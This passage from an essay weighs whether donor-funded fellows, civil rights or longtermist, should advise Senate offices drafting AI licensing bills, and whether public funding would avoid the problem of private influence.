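The civil rights foundation example tests whether critics object to private funding even when they support the cause. The foundation's fellow might push to require developers to test for discrimination before they get a licence, which Raji and many others would welcome. But a rich institution would still be choosing which expert the senator gets. *Doing Good and Doing Well*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Saunders-Hastings's view that it is "presumptively objectionable" for the very rich to control matters of common concern, and she makes no exception for causes that people like.

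Someone who accepts a civil rights fellow but rejects a longtermist one therefore needs a reason other than private payment. Two reasons are fairly good. First, the people a civil rights group claims to represent can criticise it. Second, if longtermist donors already pay for most of the outside advice on AI, a civil rights fellow would add a view the senator isn't hearing. The second reason would also support placing a longtermist fellow in an office that heard only from civil rights groups.

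If the Treasury pays, no donor buys the influence, the salary appears in public records, and voters can hold Congress responsible for the spending. Future people still have no vote, and the majority party might spend the money on experts who agree with it. A Senate office would also have to recruit, as the British government did, from a small field that donors had funded for years, and a publicly paid fellow with the same training and contacts might write the same bill. To find out what the bill had left out, the senator would have to show the draft to people who want a moratorium, people who want rules on discrimination, and small developers who oppose licensing, and employ someone who could judge their answers.
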